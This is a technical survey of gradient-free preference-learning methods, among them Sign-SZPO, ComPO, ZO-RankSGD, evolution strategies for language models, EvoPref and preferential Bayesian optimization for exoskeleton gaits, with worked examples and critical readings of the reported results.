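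Each vote gives one bit of information about the gradient. In the two-parameter example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) wins, so the method steps along it. If the method had drawn the opposite direction, that direction would have lost, and subtracting it would have produced the same step. If the votes are right and the changes are small, the average step over all random directions points along the gradient. The length of that average step doesn't reflect how steep the gradient is, so the learning rate has to fall over time to keep the updates from overshooting a good gait.

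A majority can also favour the worse policy, as it does with the brisk gait that sometimes falls down the stairs. The opposite mistake occurs in an example that Zhang and Ying construct. An old policy always has a return of 1. In one version of the example, the new policy has the following returns:

| Return of the new policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 14% |

The new policy is better because its average return is higher, at 1.3. But a judge who always picks the higher return prefers it in only 44 per cent of comparisons, and adding more judges makes the majority more likely to choose the worse policy.

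Letting the judge compare several runs at once helps. If she compares the average of four runs of the new policy with the average of four runs of the old one, the new policy wins about 61 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. But a person would find it hard to weigh four runs against four others.

More accurate judges can make this problem worse. In the same family of examples, a perfect judge favours the old policy until the new one is better by 0.375. A Bradley-Terry judge starts to favour the new policy at 0.277, because her occasional errors depend on how much the returns differ.

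The proof for Sign-SZPO reflects this limit. The expected length of the gradient is at most, apart from logarithmic factors,

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√s × N^¼) + √ε)

where s is how steeply the judge's choice probability rises when two options are equally good, and ε is roughly the smallest difference in value that the votes reliably reveal. More updates reduce the first term, and more votes or sharper judges reduce the second. The third shrinks only if each judgement covers more runs, or if the task itself involves less lopsided luck.

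### Results on HalfCheetah and Hopper

Zhang and Ying tested both methods on simulated robots with a network of about 6,000 parameters. Each method made 1,000 updates, normally with one pair of complete runs per update, and 101 simulated judges voted on each pair. All the policies started from a network that had learned to imitate 30 runs by an expert. Half of the tests used logistic judges. The other half used linear judges, while every method except Sign-SZPO and the evolution strategy still assumed a logistic link. The table gives average final returns over 50 random seeds:

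| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper when it assumed the wrong link function, while Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 on each. When ZPG assumed the correct one, the two methods scored about the same on Hopper, and ZPG scored modestly higher on HalfCheetah. Ignoring the size of each difference therefore lowers scores only a little here, and is probably worthwhile unless the link function is well known.

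The evolution strategy in this test kept whichever of two policies won. It made no use of a losing change, whereas the zeroth-order methods moved the policy in the opposite direction. They also used an optimiser that combines the latest direction with earlier ones, so each vote influenced several updates.

The reward model's poor results are weak evidence about reward models in general. Half of its runs came from the starting policy, and the reward model learned only from these, before PPO began. The policy then scored well on the predicted reward, but its true return fell below the starting level. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure when they collected comparisons only at the start. A reward model also did well on HalfCheetah in Yu's experiments.

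Each update compares only one pair, but that comparison may need many human answers. If each judge is right 55 per cent of the time, a panel of 101 reaches the right majority about 84 per cent of the time, so a single owner with the same error rate would provide a much weaker signal. The best size of change also ranged from 0.03 on Hopper to 0.3 on HalfCheetah, and finding it for a real robot would take more trial runs and votes.

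ZPG did much worse in *SP3O*, which divided its runs differently. With 1,000-step runs, each ZPG update used all 25 pairs to test one random direction among thousands, so it measured only that direction precisely. Online DPO uses every pair to adjust all the weights. With one pair per update, ZPG could have tested 25 directions in the same number of runs, but online DPO would have had to learn from one noisy pair at a time.

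Zhang and Ying's robots also moved almost predictably, so a second pair in the same direction would have added little. Starting from imitation probably helped too, since a robot that already walks needs only moderate improvements. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The good results for zeroth-order methods apply to improving a working policy when votes are easy to collect. The method that did best in *SP3O* was not part of the earlier comparison.

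### Dividing the parameters among small devices

If the maker has sold robots to many homes, the robots can share the search. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) describes a version of Sign-SZPO for this setting. It is a form of federated learning, in which many devices train one policy without sending their raw data to a central server.

The server draws +1 or −1 for every parameter and sends the list to all K devices. Each device applies the change only to its own block of parameters, runs the current and changed policies, and asks its local judges which is better. It then sends the result back to the server as one bit. Every device applies the winning changes and reverses the losing ones.

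One update needs d + K bits. For 6,000 parameters and five robots, this is 6,005 bits, or less than a kilobyte, while a single gradient in 32-bit numbers would take 24 kilobytes. Each robot stores the full policy plus a changed copy of one fifth of it, which is 40 per cent less than two full copies. The five answers allow 32 possible updates, whereas a single vote on the whole network allows two.

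Wang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, starting from policies already trained with PPO. Each device had 100 simulated judges. With the same total number of runs, the final return on HalfCheetah was 4,395 with one device and 4,425 with 15, a difference within the noise. But 15 devices needed only a fifteenth as many updates, so sharing the work saves time without requiring more runs. On all four robots, the method also did better than an alternative in which every device tested a change to the whole network and the server averaged the results. An extra panel compared each updated policy with the old one and rejected the update if it lost, which probably made training steadier.

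The method assumes that all judges have the same preferences. If one owner likes speed and another likes caution, the first may end up setting the parameters for one leg and the second may set the parameters for the other. Assigning the blocks of parameters at random before each update, as one of Wang and colleagues' calculations assumes, would at least prevent one owner from controlling the same parameters throughout.

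### When a small change has no effect

The proofs for ZPG, Sign-SZPO and the federated version all assume that the value varies smoothly with the parameters, meaning that moving the parameters by some distance changes the value's gradient by at most a constant times that distance. This holds for many neural-network policies but can fail for a policy with a hard threshold.

Suppose a robot's sensor reports its tilt in whole degrees, and the robot steps whenever the reading is above 5.5. Raising the threshold to 5.6 doesn't change its action at any reading, so any difference between the two walks is due to chance. Sign-SZPO would still move the threshold by a full update step towards whichever value won the comparison. Raising the threshold to 6.1 does change the robot's behaviour, because it then stands still at a reading of 6.

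The value is a step function of the threshold. The gradient is zero on each flat part, so a policy there meets the convergence proofs' criterion for success even if the robot walks badly. Testing smaller changes makes this problem worse because they are less likely to reach the next jump.

A finer sensor can remove the problem, because only the average value over many walks has to vary smoothly, even if the rule doesn't. If the robot's tilts are spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees, moving the threshold by 0.1 degrees changes one decision in a hundred, or about two in a crossing with 200 readings. The value can then rise or fall gradually with the threshold, so zeroth-order methods can tune some hard rules that ordinary backpropagation can't. The owner is unlikely to notice two changed decisions, though, so a move of one degree, which changes about 20, is a better first test.

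### Comparing likelihoods on stored pairs

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains language models using small random changes, even though the models' gradients can be computed. It uses existing preference pairs, and a program rather than a person checks whether each change makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Their reason is a side effect of DPO called likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends on how much training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, so it can improve while both probabilities fall. Suppose a model gives each of two short answers a probability of 0.30, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.20 and the rejected one to 0.05. The ratio rises from 1 to 4, but the model now gives some other answer 75 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which training a model to prefer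 "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, a model that had refused to help plan a terrorist infiltration began to comply after DPO training on refusals.

Earlier work linked this effect to pairs of similar answers. ComPO therefore sets aside the pairs whose log-likelihoods differ by no more than 3 under the original model, which means that one answer is at most about 20 times as likely as the other. Chen and colleagues call these pairs noisy, although their labels may be correct. They train the model with DPO on the remaining pairs and then process the noisy ones as follows:

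1. Make about 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer, each starting from the current weights.
2. Count a change as a success if the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Anything else is a failure.
3. Add up the successful directions, subtract the failed ones, and rescale the result to length 1.
4. Set the smallest entries to zero, and move the weights in the remaining direction by an amount proportional to the share of successes. Skip the update if 20 per cent or fewer succeeded.

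On one pair, an update to a Llama model raised the preferred answer's log-likelihood from −46.761 to −46.728, making that answer about 3 per cent more likely. It lowered the rejected answer's log-likelihood from −47.410 to −47.520, making that answer about 10 per cent less likely. The 2025 paper reports mixed results on the same check for Mistral-7B.

The theory behind step 3 assumes that the gradient is sparse, meaning that a few entries account for most of it. This assumption removes most of the usual dependence on the number of parameters. If s of the d entries matter, the number of comparisons per update grows with s × ln(2d/s). For 1,000 important entries among 131 million, this is about 12,500, apart from a constant factor. The practical version approximates the method in the proof by deleting small entries. For Mistral-7B, it keeps about 1 per cent of the output layer, or 1.5 million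 weights.

The proof also assumes a hidden, smooth measure of quality that improves exactly when a change counts as a success. If such a measure existed, about half of all very small random changes would improve it, except where its gradient is zero. The extended paper, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports average success counts of 242 to 591 for ten pairs. With the usual 1,600 changes for a Mistral model, this is only 15 to 37 per cent. Many changes raise or lower both likelihoods together, so both they and their opposites fail. The guarantee therefore doesn't describe the method as used in the paper, and the case for ComPO has to rest on its test results.

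The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The table gives win rates after a correction for answer length:

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on clean pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 35.8% |

According to the 2025 paper, the ComPO figures are the best of five runs, so they overstate the typical gain from its only 100 noisy pairs. For Mistral-7B Instruct, the five runs averaged 25.0 per cent, which cuts the gain from 2.0 points to 0.9, about the same as the standard deviation between runs. Raising the number of random changes to 5,400 lifted the average to 26.5 per cent, so a more careful search seems to help.

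Adding ComPO to models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, raised the win rate by 0.8 to 2.1 points. The main exception was Arena-Hard, which does not correct for length. Mistral-7B Instruct's score on that test fell from 14.4 to 10.5 per cent. The model's answers had become about 9 per cent shorter, which may explain part of the drop.

The 2026 version of ComPO adds a check on how far the model has drifted from the reference model. The model generates new, unlabelled answers, and the program takes smaller steps if their probabilities have moved too far from those under the reference model. The program also now reuses pairs that recently produced a successful update. On Gemma-3-4B, the length-corrected win rate was 38.3 per cent with DPO, 40.0 with the original ComPO and 42.6 with both additions. The gains were smaller on two other small models.

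Another argument for ComPO is its lower peak memory per processor, which Chen and colleagues measured at about 23 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B, against 77 for DPO. However, the two measurements used different hardware, and ComPO spread its work over 30 processors. Much of the saving may also come from changing only the output layer, which a gradient method could also do.

Likelihood displacement is a good reason to avoid DPO's loss on similar answers, but not necessarily to avoid gradients. A program could differentiate the two likelihoods separately and look for a direction that raises one and lowers the other, without trying 1,600 random changes. Chen and colleagues mainly compare ComPO with DPO and SimPO, not with a method of this kind. ComPO is worth trying as a small correction to a model already trained with DPO, but its results don't show that random changes work better than using gradients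 to meet the same two conditions.

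## Evolving a population of policies by ranking them

ZPG and Sign-SZPO test one changed policy at a time against the current one. An evolution strategy tests several changed policies together, ranks them, and moves the parameters towards the better ones. The robot's owner might watch five slightly different gaits and rank them, which gives the learner information about five directions from a single ranking.

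If θ is the current list of parameters, each generation has four steps:

1. Draw m random changes ε₁, …, εₘ from a bell curve centred on zero and form the policies θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the changes.
2. Run every policy and rank them from best to worst.
3. Give each policy a weight according to its rank, positive near the top and negative near the bottom.
4. Multiply each change by its policy's weight, add up the results, and move θ a short way in that direction.

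Instead of weighting policies, many evolution strategies keep the best few as parents and draw the next generation around them. A widely used version, CMA-ES, also adjusts the shape of the bell curve to search further in directions that have worked before. Zhang and Ying tested only a minimal version, with two policies per generation.

### Why the order is enough

Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, derive the weights from the pairwise comparisons that a ranking implies. When maximising, the policy ranked jth of m gets the weight m + 1 − 2j, the number of policies ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Five policies therefore get weights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

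Suppose the robot steps whenever it tilts by more than 5 degrees, and the owner ranks five gaits with different thresholds:

| Threshold | Change | Hidden return | Weight | Change × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | +0.6 | 10 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 6.1 | +1.1 | 9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5.1 | +0.1 | 7 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 4.7 | −0.3 | 4 | −2 | 0.6 |
| 4.2 | −0.8 | 1 | −4 | 3.2 |

The last column adds up to 8.4. Dividing by the ten pairs in the ranking gives 0.84, the average amount by which the better gait's threshold exceeds the worse one's. With a learning rate of 0.5, the threshold moves from 5 to 5.42.

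This calculation doesn't use the returns. If the last gait had fallen down the stairs and scored −100 instead of 1, the ranking and the update would be the same. Some evolution strategies instead weight each change by its standardised return, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations. With those weights, the fall would leave the other four between 0.42 and 0.56, and the update would hardly distinguish between those gaits. Ranking avoids this, but it also discards how bad the fall was, so a ranking strategy can still drift towards the brisk gait that usually wins but occasionally falls.

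An evolution strategy can also tune a hard rule whose value jumps. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain this with the average value of the whole population, J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)], where f is the value of one policy. Its gradient is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) × E[ε × f(θ + σε)]

The population's average value can have a derivative even where f has none. For example, the robot's sensor reads whole degrees, so its action at a reading of 6 changes only when its threshold reaches 6. With σ = 1 and a centre of 5.5, about 31 per cent of the population has a threshold above 6. Moving the centre to 5.6 raises the share to 34 per cent, so the population's average value changes gradually even though each member's value changes in jumps.

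### Racing to a reliable ranking

Running each gait only once may produce the wrong order, because a good gait can trip and a poor one can do well by chance. More runs make the ranking more reliable but slow the search. *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009) adds a race to CMA-ES that sets the number of runs separately for each policy.

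Suppose the search has to keep two of five policies. The race runs each policy and maintains a confidence interval for its average return. It drops a policy once at least two others are reliably better, and keeps a policy once it is reliably better than at least three others. Only the undecided policies get more runs. A fixed maximum number of runs ensures that the race ends even when two policies are nearly equal.

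This race needs numerical returns, but Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that the evolution strategy needs only the ranking. A race based on comparisons can therefore replace the original one without changing the rest of the method.

Ranking policies first requires turning preferences between runs into preferences between policies. Busa-Fekete and colleagues do this with win rates, which measure how often one policy's runs are preferred to another's. Because the resulting preferences can form cycles, they rank each policy by its Copeland count, the number of rivals it beats.

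Counting how many others each policy beats always puts the Smith set on top, which is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. If three of eight policies form the Smith set, each of them beats at least the five policies outside it, while each of those five loses to all three and so beats at most four.

Confidence bounds on the win rates limit each policy's possible count, and a race can use these limits to decide early. Suppose the comparisons have reliably shown that A beats C, D and E, that B beats D and E, and that C beats E:

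| Policy | Lowest possible count | Highest possible count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 1 |

The race can already discard E, because A and B are both certain to finish above it. If further comparisons show that B beats C, B's count is at least 3, and neither C nor D can exceed 2. The race then keeps A and B without determining which of them is better, or how D compares with C and E.

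Even so, this race had to determine the order of seven pairs. With win rates of 60 per cent, Hoeffding's bound requires about 150 comparisons per pair, or over 1,000 for one generation. Policies that differ clearly, as they often do early in a search, need far fewer comparisons. A wrong order in one generation also does limited harm because later generations can correct it, so a human judge's time may be better used on more generations with rougher rankings.

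Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their method on medical treatment planning, where a reward function would have to assign a number to a patient's death, and report that it performed well in these first experiments. They also prove that under certain continuity conditions there is always a lottery over policies that no single policy beats. This extends the von Neumann winner from a short list of gaits to a continuous range of parameters.

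### ZO-RankSGD and the error-free judge

Tang and colleagues' own method, ZO-RankSGD, follows the four steps above and allows for a judge who ranks only the top few. If she sees five gaits and names the best two in order, the weights are 4, 2, −2, −2 and −2. The method then divides by seven, the number of pairs whose order she has revealed.

Fully ranking a few policies can be more useful than picking the best of many. Picking the best of 100 gives 99 pairwise comparisons, but they all include the same winner, so an unlucky random change in that policy affects every comparison. Ranking ten policies gives only 45 comparisons, yet it produced better results in Tang and colleagues' tests on two mathematical functions, as their variance formula predicts.

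Tang and colleagues tested ZO-RankSGD on simulated robots against SCOBO, an earlier method that estimates a gradient from independent pairs. ZO-RankSGD received a ranking of five runs per update. It beat SCOBO when SCOBO made four comparisons per update, but lost when SCOBO made ten, the number of pairs in a ranking of five. For the same number of runs watched, five in this case, ranking worked better.

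The proof for ZO-RankSGD applies to a smooth function and a judge whose ranking is always right. After T rounds, the smallest gradient found so far has an expected length of at most a constant times √(d/T), where d is the number of parameters, so twice as many parameters need only twice as many rounds. The first term of ZPG's bound depends on d and T in the same way. ZPG's full bound is much larger because of two other terms, which come from errors in the votes and luck in the runs. ZO-RankSGD's proof excludes both by assumption. For a robot whose walks vary, an error-free ranking would have to follow the average return of each gait, even though the owner sees only a few walks.

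The stated rate also requires the changes to get smaller as the number of rounds grows, and eventually people can't tell the gaits apart. Tang and colleagues therefore advise keeping the changes just large enough to see, which leaves an error in the bound that more rounds don't remove.

ZO-RankSGD was tested on imperfect rankings, made by adding random noise to the function values before ranking them. It did about as well as a zeroth-order method that received the noisy values themselves, and better on the Rosenbrock function. On each of three simulated robot tasks, it again did about as well as that method and beat CMA-ES. The policies for these tasks had between 18 and 108 parameters, and a program ranked the runs by their true reward.

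People did the ranking in a test with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture, and similar noise usually gives a similar picture. Tang and colleagues left the model unchanged and searched over the 576 numbers that make up the starting noise. Each round showed six images:

1. The user ranked as many of the best images as she liked, and the method estimated a direction from her ranking.
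2. The next screen showed the current best image, the best one from the previous screen, and images at several distances along the estimated direction. The user picked her favourite.
3. If she picked the current best again, the method asked for another ranking and averaged the two estimates. Otherwise it continued from her new choice.

After 10 to 20 rounds, the published examples had more realistic fingers and eyes, and one now included the orange juice specified in the prompt. When CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, ranked the images for 50 rounds, some ended up worse than the originals.

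The example shows that a person can steer hundreds of parameters with at most a few dozen answers. But the researchers judged the images themselves. Users had also seen 60 to 120 images by the end, and since the method always keeps the best one, part of the improvement may come from having so many to choose from. A comparison with the best of 120 fresh random images would have separated this effect from that of the search. The search also improved one picture at a time, which is a much smaller task than finding a policy that works for every prompt.

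### Evolution with billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried evolution strategies on seven large language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 randomly changed copies per generation. Researchers had assumed for years that the method could not handle large language models, because a few random changes cover almost none of the possible directions. For each copy, the team saved only the seed of the random number generator instead of billions of random numbers, since the seed can reproduce them exactly.

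The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, after the same number of scored training examples. On the smallest model, accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither gradient method got above 0.5 per cent.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight cases, usually by three or four points or less. The two studies overlap on Countdown:

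| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The studies report similar results for evolution on the Llama model, but their GRPO figures differ by 23 points on Llama and 42 points on Qwen. Much of evolution's original lead therefore probably came from a weak GRPO baseline, although Qiu and colleagues had tuned GRPO separately for each model. Evolution remains competitive in both studies, which is surprising for a population of 30. One explanation, which *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites from other work, is that the loss has noticeable curvature in only a few directions during fine-tuning, so the search effectively covers far fewer dimensions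 than the model has parameters.

Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, a method that made much larger populations practical. A full random change to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers. EGGROLL instead multiplies a random column by a random row, which needs only 8,192 numbers and lets a processor evaluate many copies together. At large population sizes, this made training about a hundred times faster. Each change is very restricted, but the sum of thousands can alter the matrix in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) report in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the restriction adds only 0.098 per cent to the sampling variance at this width, assuming the score changes linearly near the current weights. They also cut the evaluations per random direction from two to one. In fourteen settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters, their version did significantly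 better than EGGROLL in eleven and never significantly worse, given the same time.

Sarkar and colleagues mainly used RWKV-7, a recurrent language model whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text:

| Task | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 35%, against 23% for GRPO |
| AIME 2024, a maths contest | 14 billion | from 13% to 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 14 billion | from 7% to 33% |
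| HMMT 2025, a maths contest | 14 billion | from 11% to 13% |

In the Countdown comparison, each method ran on one processor for the same amount of time. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64, so the choice of model favoured EGGROLL. The two methods performed about the same on Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design.

Another experiment used evolution to train a small language model from scratch with integer weights, which ordinary backpropagation can't adjust. The population grew to 1,048,576. The model predicted text better than a transformer of the same depth and width trained with gradients on equally large batches, but training it took about 180 times as many processor hours. This experiment is still the clearest case for evolution here, because the model itself lacks a usable gradient.

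Abdi and colleagues also used HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, to check whether their Qwen model kept its earlier abilities while it learned Countdown. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. With the evolution strategy, it fell by about 10 per cent from its peak, and it kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off at around 200 updates.

The likely cause is that the evolution strategy changes every weight at random, and most of these changes are irrelevant to the task, but nothing in the Countdown score counteracts them. After 500 updates, the weights had moved about a thousand times as far from their starting point as with GRPO, which had left roughly 95 per cent of them practically unchanged.

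Qiu and colleagues had seen the opposite in a different test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, and the evolution strategy kept its answers closer to the original model's than GRPO did at a similar reward. With little or no penalty for drifting, GRPO sometimes led the model to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, which never happened with the evolution strategy. But they measured drift on the same kind of question they trained on, which can't reveal damage to unrelated abilities. Abdi and colleagues did test an unrelated ability, but only one, on one small model with a population of 30. A larger population would average out more of the random movement, so the model might forget less. Until someone tests this, it is sensible to end training when the new task stops improving and to check some old tasks as well.

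None of these experiments used human comparisons. Programs checked the arithmetic and the maths answers, and the reward for short answers was the difference in length from a reference answer. Qiu and colleagues standardised the numerical scores and left out rank weighting to keep the method simple, and Sarkar and colleagues standardised scores question by question. Rank weights could replace these scores, but the number of answers is a bigger obstacle to using human comparisons. One EGGROLL run on school maths problems generated 8,192 answers in each of 260 updates, or 2.1 million in total. People could not rank that many, so the experiments support evolution with an automatic judge but provide little evidence about evolution with a human one.

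### EvoPref and the value of many models

A population can also be the final product. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *EvoPref* that gradient training settles on one style of answer and neglects minority preferences. Their method evolves 32 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B over 50 generations. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed.

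EvoPref scores each adapter on three objectives, so it can't rank all the adapters in a single order. One adapter dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Selection favours adapters that no other adapter dominates and breaks ties in favour of those with few similar neighbours (the crowding rule). EvoPref also divides the range of possible scores into 1,000 cells and keeps an archive of the best adapter found in each. New adapters are randomly changed copies of selected ones, and about 30 per cent of them also mix in weights from an adapter in the archive.

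All three scores are automatic. A reward model rates helpfulness, a classifier called Llama Guard rates harmlessness, and honesty is the share of correct answers to 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The training data contains 170,000 human comparisons, but EvoPref uses only the prompts.

Guo and colleagues' main measure is coverage, the share of 50 groups of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60 per cent. The table gives medians:

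| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% |
| Random search | 68.8% |
| ORPO, a DPO variant without a reference model | 70.0% |
| CMA-ES | 72.5% |
| EvoPref with 8 adapters | 75.1% |
| EvoPref with 32 adapters | 82.5% |
| EvoPref with 64 adapters | 84.2% |
| EvoPref with 32 adapters, no crowding rule | 70.0% |

Each of the main methods had 48 processor hours, but EvoPref produces an archive of about 187 adapters, while ORPO produces one model. In the theory behind EvoPref, a set's coverage is the number of preference types that appear anywhere in it, so adding members can't lower it. ORPO's 70 per cent corresponds to 35 of the 50 groups. If a second gradient-trained model passed seven of the remaining 15, the pair would cover 84 per cent, more than EvoPref covers with 32 adapters. Guo and colleagues don't test such a pair, so equal computing time doesn't make the comparison fair.

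But the number of models can't explain the whole result. Without the crowding rule, EvoPref still evolved a population, yet its coverage was no better than ORPO's. The adapters have to differ in useful ways, and the crowding rule evidently makes them do so. Several gradient-trained models might also differ if each were trained with different weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier method that trains separate models for different rewards and then blends their weights. That method would have been a natural comparison. Random search also covers more than DPO, which is odd, so a difference of a few points in coverage may not mean much.

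The archive is useful only if someone can choose the right adapter for each user or prompt, so a developer who has to ship a single model gets much less from it. The adapter that Guo and colleagues picked for safety answered 93.8 per cent of adversarial prompts safely, compared with 89.7 per cent for ORPO, but it scored 74.8 per cent on RewardBench, a general test of preferences, where ORPO scored 75.0. The safety figure is also biased in EvoPref's favour, because Llama Guard helped to select the adapters and then graded them. The TruthfulQA result has the same problem on a smaller scale, because 100 of the 817 test questions had already been used for scoring during training.

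A fairer experiment would divide the 48 hours among several gradient-trained models with different priorities, give them the same three scores to learn from, and let people with different tastes choose from each collection.

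## Searching over programs, prompts and controller settings

Zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies rely on small numerical changes, which can't be made to the text of a prompt or program. They can be made to a controller with six numerical settings, but the owner can hardly tell the two resulting walks apart, so her answers are of little use. For these policies, it makes more sense to try clearly different alternatives and use every earlier answer to choose what to try next.

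### Fitting a smooth utility to comparisons

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) named a search of this kind for numerical settings. The search keeps an estimate of how much the owner would like every possible setting, including those she has never seen. How much she would like a setting is its utility, f, which is hidden and corresponds to the value of a policy.

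The estimate is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Before the first answer, the utility of each setting follows a bell curve centred on zero, and settings that lie close together have strongly correlated utilities. An answer about one step length therefore also shifts the estimates for similar step lengths. In the version that Cercola and colleagues set out, the link function is the Probit one:

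P(x preferred to y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y)) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and σ is the size of the random error in the owner's impression of each gait.

Suppose the robot can take steps of 20, 30, 40 or 50 cm. Each utility starts with a variance of 1. Let the correlation be 0.6 between neighbouring settings, 0.13 between settings two places apart and 0.01 between the two ends, and let σ² be 0.1. The owner watches steps of 20 and 30 cm and prefers 30. One round of the calculation then goes as follows:

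1. Before her answer, the difference she perceives between the two gaits has an average of 0 and a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.6) + 2 × 0.1 = 1.
2. Her answer reveals that the difference is positive. The positive half of this bell curve has an average of 0.80.
3. The estimate for each setting moves by 0.80 times its correlation with 30 cm minus its correlation with 20 cm. For 40 cm this is 0.80 × (0.6 − 0.13) = 0.38.
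4. The standard deviations shrink slightly, because one answer removes only a little uncertainty.
5. The next candidate is the setting with the highest upper bound, here the estimate plus one standard deviation.

| Step length | Estimated utility | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | −0.32 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 30 cm | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| 40 cm | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| 50 cm | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

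The robot has never taken a 40 cm step, but 40 cm scores highest because the curve continues the upward trend from 20 to 30. The owner next compares it with 30 cm, the best setting she has tried. If she prefers 30, the estimates for both 40 and 50 fall. A more exploratory rule that added five standard deviations would have picked 50 cm, where the estimate is least certain. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) also describes pairing the current best with a new candidate, but picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement.

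The calculation is exact after one answer. After several answers, the distribution no longer has a simple formula, so programs usually approximate it with the bell curve that fits best around its peak (the Laplace approximation).

Unlike Sign-SZPO, this method refits its whole estimate to all the answers so far, which is why it can work with a few dozen. But it depends on the utility being smooth. If the robot trips whenever its steps exceed 45 cm, a smooth curve blurs the sudden drop in utility, and the search may propose 46 cm.

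### Exoskeleton gaits chosen by their wearers

The best evidence from real users comes from exoskeletons, motorised frames that help people walk. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used one called Atalante, which moves the wearer's legs. After each answer, their program drew one plausible utility curve at random and ran the best gait on that curve. The wearer compared it only with the previous gait, because people had trouble remembering more than two. Wearers could also ask for a longer or shorter step, and the program then recorded the suggested gait as better than the one just tried.

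After 20 trials, each wearer tried three step lengths in random order, including those with the highest and lowest estimated utility and one in between. All three wearers ranked them in the order the model predicted, without knowing which was which. The chance of all three rankings matching at random is 1 in 216, but telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test.

This program recalculated the utility of every possible gait after each answer, which quickly becomes impractical as settings are added, because ten values for each of six settings give a million gaits. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) instead drew a random line through the current best gait in each round and considered only the points on that line and the gaits already tried. Six people with no exoskeleton experience tuned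 the length, duration, width and height of their steps and two pelvis angles in about an hour of testing. They then compared the final gait with random ones, without knowing that the search had ended.

*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tunes a lighter device that assists the hips. Its six settings fix the timing and strength of three points on a curve of assistance over one stride. The program picks both options in each pair by maximising the estimated utility plus a multiple of the uncertainty, with a larger multiple for one option so that it explores more. The multiples shrink as answers accumulate. To reduce the number of answers needed, the program draws 90 per cent of its candidates from a region around the settings with the highest estimates, and the rest from the whole range.

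| Study | People | Settings tuned | Length of search | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 1 | 20 trials | 3 of 3 rankings matched |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2020 | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | won 20 of 24 comparisons with random gaits |
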